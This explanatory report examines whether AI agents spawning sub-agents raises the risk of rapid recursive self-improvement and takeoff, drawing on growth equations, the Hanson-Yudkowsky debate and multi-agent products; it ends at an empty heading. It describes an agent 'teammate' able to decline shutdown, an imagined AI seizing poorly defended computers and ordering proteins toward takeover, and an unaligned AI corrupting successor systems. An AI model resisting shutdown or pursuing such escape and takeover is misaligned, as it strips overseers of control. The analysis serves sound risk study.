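# Whether AI systems that spawn sub-agents change the risk of rapid recursive self-improvement

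## What spawning agents means, and what could go fast

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, using tools such as a web search or a code editor and taking in the results before it continues. Many agents can now start other agents, hand them part of the work and collect what they produce, which developers call spawning. The agent that starts the others is the orchestrator, and the agents it starts are sub-agents. Some of the work that agents divide up this way is AI research, which raises the question of whether spawning makes a fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability more likely.

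The argument that spawning sub-agents raises the risk of rapid self-improvement is mostly about labour. A company with enough chips can start ten thousand copies of a model in an afternoon, far faster than it could hire that many good researchers. If those copies do useful AI research, the next model arrives sooner and does the research better. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) makes a modest part of this argument, saying that parallel work shortens the wait for results, so developers can try more ideas and algorithms improve faster. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms of parallel agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. Experiments can settle some of the disagreement, such as how much duplicate work a team of agents does, but much of it comes from ambiguous terms. "Creating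 an agent" can mean several quite different acts, "takeoff" can refer to several different dangers, and people often take an argument that holds in one case and apply it to another where it doesn't.

### One run from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an orchestrator at work. A user asks for the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory file. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the system cuts off text past 200,000 tokens, or word fragments, so the plan could otherwise be lost.

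The lead agent then splits the question, perhaps by company, and starts several sub-agents. Each gets a written brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools to use, and the limits of its task. Each also has its own context window, so the web pages one sub-agent reads don't take up space in another's. The sub-agents search at the same time, assess what they find, and send condensed versions to the lead agent, which merges them. If something is missing, the lead agent starts more sub-agents or changes the plan. Otherwise, it passes everything to a final agent, which matches the claims to their sources before the user gets a single answer.

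Much can go wrong when a lead agent splits up a task. When an early version of Anthropic's lead agent told its sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In other early runs, the lead agent started fifty sub-agents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding rules to the prompt that called for one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. People had therefore decided much of the division of labour before the run began. Epoch AI expected such hand-written rules to fade as developers trained models to decide how many agents to start and how to divide a task.

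By late 2026, sub-agents had fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, a sub-agent that a user defines runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. It normally receives none of that conversation beyond a brief from the orchestrator, and it returns only its final report. A variant called a fork receives the whole conversation. The 2025 system made the lead agent wait for each batch of sub-agents to finish, but Claude Code runs them in the background by default while the main agent keeps working. Up to twenty can run at once, and sub-agents can start their own, to a depth of three layers. Users can change both limits, and there is no cap on the total number of sub-agents in a session.

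A sub-agent stops once it has reported, but its transcript stays on disk for thirty days by default, and the orchestrator can usually resume it with its full history.

Models that can spawn sub-agents do not always do so. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asked models questions about large codebases, a task well suited to delegation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 started at least one sub-agent in 96% and 99% of trials, respectively, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had a delegation tool, used it in about 1%. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole code repositories. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never delegated on two tasks where the prompt allowed but did not require it. GPT-5.6 Sol started between 4 and 20 sub-agents per run, but in 29 of 30 runs they wrote none of the code, so the number of sub-agents alone does not show how much labour spawning adds.

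Coding agents are now ordinary tools. In JetBrains' 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% used one at least weekly, according to *AI Coding Agents*, Plushcap's summary of the results. Teams of agents are less common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more at once at some point each week. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 its heaviest internal users were regularly running over 60 hours of agent work a day. The last two figures count agents running side by side for one person, so they are only a rough guide to how often one agent starts another.

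### Copies, lasting agents and successors

The sub-agents in the board-member example are temporary copies, or nearly so, and each takes seconds to make. A copy differs from the original only in its instructions and context. It has the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that largely determine what a model can do.

A lasting agent has tasks or goals of its own that continue beyond a single errand. Today's products contain early forms of this. Claude Code can give a sub-agent a memory directory that persists between conversations, where it builds up notes on a project. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a further step, "teammates" that stay available through a session, message one another directly and pick the next free task from a shared list. If the lead agent asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can decline and give a reason. The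 feature is experimental and off by default, and the tasks still come from a user's project. But it is easy to imagine an agent with a budget and a standing assignment that keeps going long after its creator has stopped.

A successor is a new system with different weights or a different design. Making one normally takes a training run, which can be short and cheap for a small adjustment but very long and expensive for a frontier model.

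These can feed into each other. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Tang (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B propose ways of dividing work among copies of itself, run them, and score the results. Tang then trained the model further on the records of those runs and repeated the cycle once with the improved model. Performance per token of output rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four benchmarks. The copies were temporary, but training on their work produced new weights, and so a successor model, though one not very different from the original.

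Spawning temporary copies is not in itself self-improvement. A thousand copies do more work than one, and their combined answer may be better than any single copy's, but each copy is exactly as able as the original, and the original is unchanged when they stop. Spawning leads to improvement only if the copies' work goes into something that lasts, such as better training code.

A more reassuring argument is that an AI with goals would hesitate to create a more capable agent, since the new agent's goals might differ from its own. This argument applies to newly trained successors, because training can change goals in ways the parent may be unable to check. It gives an AI far less reason to avoid running a copy of itself for ten minutes on a narrow task. It is harder to say whether the argument applies to long-lasting agents, which may have the same weights as their creator but could come to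 behave differently after months of separate instructions and memories.

Making copies and building a successor also differ in speed. Chips and money limit the number of copies, while a successor also takes time to train and test. Evidence that copies can multiply within minutes would not show that capability can increase that quickly.

### Recursive self-improvement

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the idea that AI could drive its own progress to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than people can, including better versions of itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord points out that this step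 implicitly repeats, with one AI creating a second, which is better at AI research and creates a third, and so on.

Good's short argument leaves out the quantities that matter most for takeoff. The process can level off if each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last, and it may never look like an explosion to the people living through it if each round takes two years. Much of Ord's mathematics concerns the length of a round, which is called the generation time. Good began with a machine already better than everyone at everything, whereas current versions of the argument need only an AI that does a useful share of AI research. Good also wrote of one machine, but whether a single system or a population of them would do the improving is a separate dispute.

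This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), and writers define it more or less strictly. Ord's very broad definition covers cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where AI does all of it, and gains that explode as well as gains that soon fizzle out. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, requires that a gain strengthen the system's capacity to make further gains, so repeated optimization is not enough. RSI is plainly under way by Ord's definition, but that by itself tells us little about takeoff. The evidence for RSI by Wen's definition is thinner. Wen finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

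The word "self" causes trouble too, because both a system that edits itself and a system that helps to build the next one go by the name of RSI. Anthropic's engineers had a small case of the first. They gave an agent a badly described tool; the agent tried the tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. (To pass Wen's test, the faster agents would also have to be better at writing tool descriptions.)

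The more common case is AI that helps build the next system. The AI writes training code, runs experiments or finds a better algorithm, and a company uses the results to train a new model. Every round involves a training run, tests and, at present, people who can decide not to continue. A system that edits itself might skip all of these. Building a new system also leaves the old one in existence, so a question of trust can arise between the two.

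Spawning sub-agents changes how much research labour (useful thinking applied to AI research at one time) goes into a round of either process, and perhaps how soon the round ends. Whether the effect is large depends on how well the work can be divided and on what else has to happen before the round can end.

### What "takeoff" puts together

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This report calls a takeoff fast if it takes months or less, but usage varies. In CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, a slow takeoff can last only months, and a fast one takes days or hours. CeSIA also separates speed from continuity, which is about how surprising the progress is. Capability could rise very quickly along a curve that forecasters had predicted, or slowly with sudden jumps.

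The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-making agency at the highest level in the world, with no rival able to check it. A world government would qualify, and so would a million agents that reliably acted as one. CeSIA calls a takeoff unipolar when one AI system or organization pulls decisively ahead of the rest. That leader would not necessarily be a singleton, because the others might keep enough power to check it.

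Takeoff risk can refer to how fast capability rises, how concentrated it becomes, or whether people keep control. These affect one another. Ord notes that RSI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. A three-month lead that is small when progress is slow could be decisive when it is fast. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and bigger jumps between models remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately capable ones. Ord also mentions that a single unaligned AI inside the loop could deliberately corrupt every later system, a failure of control that could happen even at a moderate pace.

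So none of these components can be inferred from another. If cheap agent teams sped up research at a dozen rival companies, capability would rise faster, but no single company would necessarily pull ahead. If one company raced ahead but could still halt its agents at any moment, speed and concentration would both be high, but a very small number of people would still have control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses the last component as a gap G(t), the capability of AI systems at time t minus the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither term has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand. The gap can widen without a loss of control if safeguards have margin to spare, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. The paper also describes a route to permanent disempowerment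 without a fast takeoff, in which people hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back.

Spawning sub-agents can make AI systems both easier and harder to control. Claude Code keeps a separate transcript for each sub-agent, which helps anyone reconstructing what happened in a run. But twenty sub-agents working at once write far more than a person could read while the run is still going.

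## One self-improving mind or a population of agents

Most early writers on fast takeoff imagined a single AI that would rewrite its own code, become more capable, and outpace everyone else before they could react. An orchestrator with thousands of sub-agents doesn't look much like that, and some recent writers conclude that the old picture is mistaken. They may be right, but takeoff could still be fast, and power could still be concentrated.

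### The single self-improver

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the single-AI picture against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. The posts fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for a sudden leap in an AI's capability.)

Yudkowsky argued that, historically, the products of a design process have accumulated while the process itself has hardly changed. Natural selection produced brains, but brains didn't redesign natural selection. Human brains then produced science and industry but stayed much as evolution had left them. An AI able to rewrite all of its own code could improve the part of itself that does the designing. Yudkowsky thought this would break the pattern so completely that past rates of economic growth were no guide to what would follow.

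Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, puts the idea in a simple mathematical form, where y is the AI's ability, t is time and m is a constant. If people of fixed ability improve the AI, y grows linearly, y = mt. If the AI improves itself, y grows in proportion to its current value, dy/dt = my. The solution is y = e^(mt), the formula for compound interest. Yudkowsky didn't think a real AI would follow so smooth a curve. He expected self-improvement either to stall or to become too fast for people to follow, because a pace in between would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. A reader replied under the post that m can have any value. The reader is right about the equation, so compounding alone doesn't make takeoff fast. With m at 0.02 per year, ability doubles in 35 years; with m at 20, it doubles in under two weeks.

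More hardware could speed up self-improvement. In the same post, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve itself only ten times as fast, but that would still cut fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware. This comes close to spawning sub-agents, since the easiest way for a current model to use 10,000 times the hardware is to run 10,000 copies. But Yudkowsky pictured one mind growing larger, and expected much less from adding more minds. He wrote that four chimpanzees don't equal a human, and that a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them aren't as good as one who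 has read them all.

Yudkowsky's AI ends up far ahead of everyone, and Bostrom's work considers what such a lead could mean. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could become a singleton by stopping others from catching up. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops this route and calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he set no deadline, and a world government would count.

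Getting from one improving program to one ruler of the world takes at least six premises:

1. A single project, with a tiny share of the world's resources, can do most of the work of improving its AI.
2. Each improvement helps the AI to find the next, by enough that progress speeds up instead of fading.
3. A round of improvement is short, with no long wait for experiments or new chip factories.
4. The project keeps its gains to itself.
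5. Rivals a little way behind can neither catch up nor stop it in time.
6. However much the AI rewrites, enlarges or copies itself, it goes on acting as one agent.

Hanson still describes the scenario as starting from a tiny share, though this may look like a caricature. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later summary in which a small team with such a share finds one big innovation in software architecture. A fast takeoff needs only accelerating returns and short rounds. The premises about secrecy, rivals and unity affect who ends up in control.

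### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted that a single project could make the necessary improvements or would keep the gains. The debate opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

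Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools, including better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his similar view that intelligence itself consists of having many tools that are not fully general. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better software did little to improve the brains writing it.

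Later evidence favours Hanson on how progress happens. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year over the past decade. They attribute this largely to many small changes that add up, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But a company might hope to get thousands of small insights by running thousands of copies of a model. Hanson assumed that a large community of tool-builders would be spread over many firms, as it always had been. Spawning sub-agents could give one firm a community of its own. The users would be harder to replace, because much of a tool's improvement comes from people trying it in places its makers never thought of.

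Hanson also appealed to economic history. He estimated that the last three major accelerations in growth, which came with humans, farming and industry, were similar in size, whereas Yudkowsky's theory implies that the first, which brought human culture, should be much larger than the other two. But three cases are very few, and farming and industry left the human brain unchanged, whereas Yudkowsky expects the minds behind future growth to be redesigned. Hanson's stronger point was that an AI able to change its own design may lack the wisdom to improve it, which applies to many agents as much as to one.

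Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what decides whether a leader pulls away from its competitors. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when firms need inputs from one another, share standards, or leak information. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. They disagreed about how strong each factor would be for AI.

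*Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps these disagreements, separates the cases by what a project does with its advances. If selling them immediately brings in the most money, anyone with capital can keep up. If the project keeps them secret but rents out its AI, rivals can still use that AI to help build their own. But a leading project might at some point stop selling and put all of its AI's work into self-improvement. Hanson's argument is weakest here, because a company that sells its best agents today may stop once they are worth more to it in-house. It would then lose revenue that helps pay for the chips the agents run on, however.

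### Services, patchworks and societies

The engineer K. Eric Drexler offered another alternative to the single mind, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Many AI systems, each with a bounded task, could together do what people expect of a general AI, including AI research. One service might propose new model designs and another test them, and developers would use the designs that work to build better services. The technology would improve in a loop, although no service would have to rewrite itself or have goals beyond its task.

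Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on Drexler's work in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do any task people routinely do.) To write a financial report, for example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them in code, and an orchestrator combines the results. Their main argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will want cheaper specialists and good ways of routing work among them.

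Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses*, an essay on the same hypothesis, connects it to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets beat central planners because knowledge is scattered among many people in partial and contradictory pieces. This argument fits agents in different firms, each with private data, much better than a thousand sub-agents of one orchestrator. The sub-agents start with the same weights, so they mostly know the same things, and they can share the rest far faster than people can. Today's agent teams are often far from a patchwork. Genewein and colleagues observe that their specialization is often superficial, consisting of different prompts for one generalist model, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

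In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that intelligence has always been social, because language, writing and bureaucracy let groups do what no member could do alone. In their view, agents that fork into copies, divide up a problem and recombine the results would be the next step. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce a debate among several voices as they work, and that this explains why they do better on hard problems. Models develop this behaviour even when training rewards only accuracy.

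That finding fits poorly with the conclusion, because all those voices belong to one model with one set of weights. A single system can apparently get the benefits of argument without other agents. The historical examples do show that groups matter, but they took centuries or far longer, so we can infer little from them about how fast a society of software would develop. In any case, Evans and colleagues also expect an intelligence explosion, though one spread across many minds.

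Yudkowsky's remark about chimpanzees is a fair objection to the idea that connecting enough weak agents would produce a superintelligence. It applies less to current practice, where sub-agents can run on the same frontier model as the orchestrator, so a developer can use a more capable model and also run more copies of it.

### Many agents, fast takeoff

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) does not assume a single program. He uses the word "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups, and asks whether one AI or a worldwide population of AIs could go critical, as a nuclear pile does. Whether a pile goes critical depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to, and the arithmetic is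 the same whether that improvement happens within one AI or across a population.

Suppose that twelve companies use agents for AI research, and that each unit of improvement at a company leads to 0.2 units of further improvement there. If the companies share nothing, then k, the total further improvement from each unit, is 0.2, and the first unit leads to only 1.25 units in all (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ...). If they sell or leak their advances, so that each unit also brings 0.1 units at each of the other eleven companies, k is 0.2 + 11 × 0.1 = 1.3. Each round of improvement across the population is then larger than the last, although no company could have achieved this alone. The numbers are invented, but they show a gap in the argument that having many agents makes progress slow. Hanson relies on trade and leaks to stop one project from dominating, but they can also speed up all the projects together.

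How fast a population takes off depends on the length of a round as well as on k. The first nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its neutrons every two minutes. It was that slow because the reaction couldn't grow without the 0.6% of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. Companies that pass on improvements through sales, papers and job changes have similar delays. A single project could avoid many of these delays, and agents that exchange work directly would shorten them.

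Even Hanson's forecast is fast by everyday standards. Yudkowsky places it at a k slightly above 1, and cites Hanson's prediction of a world economy that doubles every month to every year, compared with roughly every two decades now. Much of their disagreement was about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a sudden jump. A patchwork of agents might become generally capable gradually, as agents pick up skills, or abruptly, when somebody introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing tools, even if no other agent improves. They propose automatically monitoring agent markets for warning signs, such as an agent that creates new agents unusually fast or a group that monopolizes computing power, and suggest isolating those agents and capping their resources in response. They also argue that many agents may be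 easier to govern than one, because overseers can watch what passes between agents more easily than what goes on inside a model. That helps only if someone is able to watch, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a patchwork AGI could arise without anyone recognizing it at once.

A better orchestrator brings a one-off gain, but a sustained takeoff would need the population to keep improving. Genewein and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which they call cooperative recursive self-improvement (RSI). Specialization saves resources, the group uses those resources to add agents, and a larger group can support further specialization. They don't know whether this will matter much for AI. They also warn that any form of RSI may stall, because experiments take time and methods for evaluating the results may not keep up.

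### Many agents, one actor

Many programs can also act as one, so counting programs can overstate the number of actors. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". A world state could be a singleton even if its billions of people each pursued their own goals, and a population without a government would count if all its members had come to hold the same values. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one.

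Suppose a company sets 100,000 sub-agents to work on AI research. They resemble a population, since each knows only part of the project, some repeat each other's work, and some are assigned to find fault with the rest. But they all report to one orchestrator, their code goes into one training run, and the new weights stay in one data centre. The company is UberTool with software as its staff. The forking agents that Evans and colleagues describe also concentrate the gains in one place, because their results are recombined. Such a group could be even more centralized than a human organization of its size because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every member directly, with much less need for layers of managers.

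A population of agents acts like a single mind only while its members both pool their gains and share goals. When a developer sells a model to a thousand customers, the agents they run are nearly identical, but most of the benefit goes to the customers, who may be rivals. If agents pooled their gains but had different goals, they would be more like the employees of an ordinary firm, who can bargain, leak information or leave. Tomašev and colleagues expect less conflict among copies of one base model, though only experiments can show whether copies with different instructions behave alike. Successors are a harder case, and the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI may not want to create agents it cannot trust.

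A population that acts as one also needn't be acting for itself. While people direct the orchestrator, the actor is the company.

### Where the two sides disagree

A rough calculation illustrates Ord's point that a short lead counts for more when progress is fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, a measure that combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival has about 1.8 times as much effective compute. If growth sped up to tenfold every five weeks or so, the same lead would give it about 300 times as much, unless the rival also got faster at copying.

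A factor of 300 would be decisive only if the AI could turn it into power outside the data centre. In the explosion scenario Yudkowsky sketches, the AI learns to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular factories. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but this hasn't led to molecular factories. Yudkowsky had a far more capable AI in mind, so this doesn't refute his scenario, but it does show how much the scenario depends on the steps after protein prediction. Someone who doubts those steps can accept a fast takeoff and still doubt that a short lead would be decisive.

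| Premise | Single self-improver | Population of agents | What spawning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the labour comes from | One project, whose AI does most of the work of improving itself | Many firms, services and users, who each add small advances | One project can start a large research staff of its own |
| Whether gains are pooled | The project keeps its gains and reinvests them | Sales, rentals and leaks spread the gains | Sub-agents report to one orchestrator, but developers also sell agents to rivals |
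| Whether created agents keep their creator's goals | Copies and successors keep them, so the whole system acts as one | Agents serve different owners and may have different goals | Copies start with the same weights; successors may turn out differently |
| Whether a short lead is decisive | Yes, because the leader improves faster than rivals can copy | No, because rivals can buy, copy or jointly resist | If it speeds up research, the same lead in months is worth more |

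## How extra agents enter the equations of self-improvement

The case for a fast takeoff depends on AI agents supplying research labour. Many recent models of recursive self-improvement (RSI) borrow economists' standard equation for how research labour turns into progress. The equation has no term for orchestrators or sub-agents, but it implies that starting more agents can make progress much faster and doesn't by itself make progress accelerate.

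### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. The number of researchers had grown exponentially over the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant, and Jones's model could explain why. In the notation Ord uses, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, at most 1, represents the stepping-on-toes effect, the loss from duplication and coordination when more researchers work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

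The other exponent contains β, which represents the fishing-out effect. New ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate halves each time technology improves fourfold.

A fixed research staff therefore can't keep technology growing exponentially. Jones suggested that technology still grew exponentially because it also let the population grow, and a larger population made up for the harder problems. AI could make this loop much shorter, because better software can enlarge the research staff directly.

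### Replacing researchers with chips

To apply the equation to AI, Ord lets A stand for computational efficiency, meaning how much useful thinking a given amount of computing yields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) do the same in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* This avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, and it makes research labour easy to write down:

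L = C × A

C is the computing power, or compute, that a project devotes to improving its AI. Suppose a data centre can run 5,000 agents. If better software halves the compute each agent needs, the same chips can run 10,000. (The formula assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, their labour needs a term of its own.)

Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

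Efficiency now appears in both the original factor, A^(1−β), and a new factor, A^λ, because better software now means more researchers. Multiplying these factors and again dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, since an exponential's growth rate is constant. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises.

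Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model without exponents to show how a growing number of agents competes with the growing difficulty of research. Each agent writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two agents. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of agents. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs 3 papers and takes a month and a half, the third is faster still, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

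In Jones's terms, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ = 0.75, β = 0.25 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 41 months. If the values are swapped, so that λ = 0.25 and β = 0.75, the doublings lengthen from 12 months to 17 and then 24. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 40 months in the first case and 75 years in the second.

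Taken literally, the equation means that efficiency reaches infinity in month 41 in the faster case. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would happen. Efficiency presumably has some upper limit, and a round of improvement can't become arbitrarily short. The claim is only that the curve might fit well for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability.

Ord also points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. The agents get cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but they don't get any smarter. Real AI research would presumably make agents both cheaper and smarter, so the model is something like a lower bound. The model is unusually relevant to spawning sub-agents because it consists almost entirely of a growing number of equally able workers.

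### Two quantities called r

Ord and Forethought both summarize the outcome with a number called r, but they define it differently. Under both definitions, growth accelerates when r is above 1. Ord's r is the exponent on A in the last equation, 1 + λ − β. Forethought's r is the number of times software capacity doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's terms. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but an estimate of one can't be used as a value for the other. The table assumes a first doubling of 12 months throughout.

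| λ | β | 1 + λ − β | λ/β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 75 years |

The top two rows have the same λ/β but quite different speeds. In Forethought's illustration of acceleration, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, which corresponds to a λ/β of 3 with no stepping-on-toes effect (λ = 1). If agents get in each other's way, progress with the same ratio still accelerates, but the doubling time shrinks by less at each step.

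### What starting more agents changes

In L = C × A, labour depends on the chips and on how efficiently the software uses them, not on the number of agents. If all a company's chips are already busy and it splits a job among a hundred sub-agents, each gets a hundredth of the compute, and the total labour stays the same.

The exception is a company whose chips would otherwise sit idle. Forethought estimates that the compute needed to train a frontier model is enough to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. A single agent, writing one word at a time, would leave nearly all of that compute unused. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of a technology that lets a research project productively use more compute at once.

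So the formula L = C × A holds only if enough agents are already running to fill the chips. An orchestrator could start them, but so could an engineer with a script. Once the chips are full, further sub-agents add nothing to L. A good orchestrator could still help by dividing the work so that fewer agents repeat each other's work, which would raise λ.

Hundreds of thousands of copies may also do the work of far fewer human researchers. Forethought acknowledges that the first AI able to fully automate the work might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. Ten million such systems would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until they became more efficient.

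Suppose, though, that filling idle chips does raise research labour a hundredfold. With λ = 0.5, progress becomes 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. With λ = 0.75 it becomes about 32 times as fast, and with λ = 0.25 only about 3 times. This speedup happens only once, because another tenfold gain from adding agents at λ = 0.5 would require a hundred times as many again, and the company has run out of idle chips.

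A one-time gain can still matter more than the feedback for a long time. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and a fixed research staff would take 12 months to double efficiency the first time. The same staff would need about 22 years to improve efficiency a hundredfold, because each doubling is harder than the last. A fixed staff a hundred times as large would need 26 months. If the staff instead started at the original size and grew in proportion to efficiency, as it does when software supplies the labour, the hundredfold improvement would take about five and a half years. With both the larger starting staff and the feedback, it would take under seven months.

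But only the feedback changes the shape of the curve. With a fixed staff, progress slows however large the staff is. With the feedback, growth holds steady when λ equals β and accelerates when λ is larger, whatever the staff's starting size. Extra compute enters the equation through C^λ, which multiplies the speed but doesn't change the exponent on A. In the accelerating example above, a hundredfold increase in initial labour would cut the 41 months to a little over one. In the slowing example, the same increase would cut the first doubling from 12 months to about 4, but the next two would still take longer, at roughly 5 and 8 months.

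Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets a similar result from a different model, which includes a delay before each improvement leads to better research. Like Yudkowsky's k, Burtsev's test is whether each gain leads to a larger one, but it also accounts for research getting harder. In the basic model, adding compute or researchers speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether the process passes this test. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying process can look ordinary at first.

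Sub-agents might change a quantity in Burtsev's version, the fraction of a potential gain that survives the whole development process, including review, testing and integration into the next model. Suppose each unit of improvement could lead to 1.5 units of further improvement, after allowing for the growing difficulty. If 60% of that survives, each unit leads to 0.9 more, and successive gains shrink. If better-organized agents raise the fraction to 80%, each unit leads to 1.2 more, and successive gains grow. More agents could also lower the fraction, since human review and experimental capacity may not keep up with their output.

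A one-time gain can still be dangerous. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, even if the shape of the growth curve did not change. Forethought considers a case where λ/β is only 0.7, so progress slows from the start. If running AI researchers on all the available chips has cut the first doubling of software capacity to a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Capacity still rises about thirtyfold in under a year, and the systems being improved can already do all of AI research.

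### Estimating the exponents from past progress

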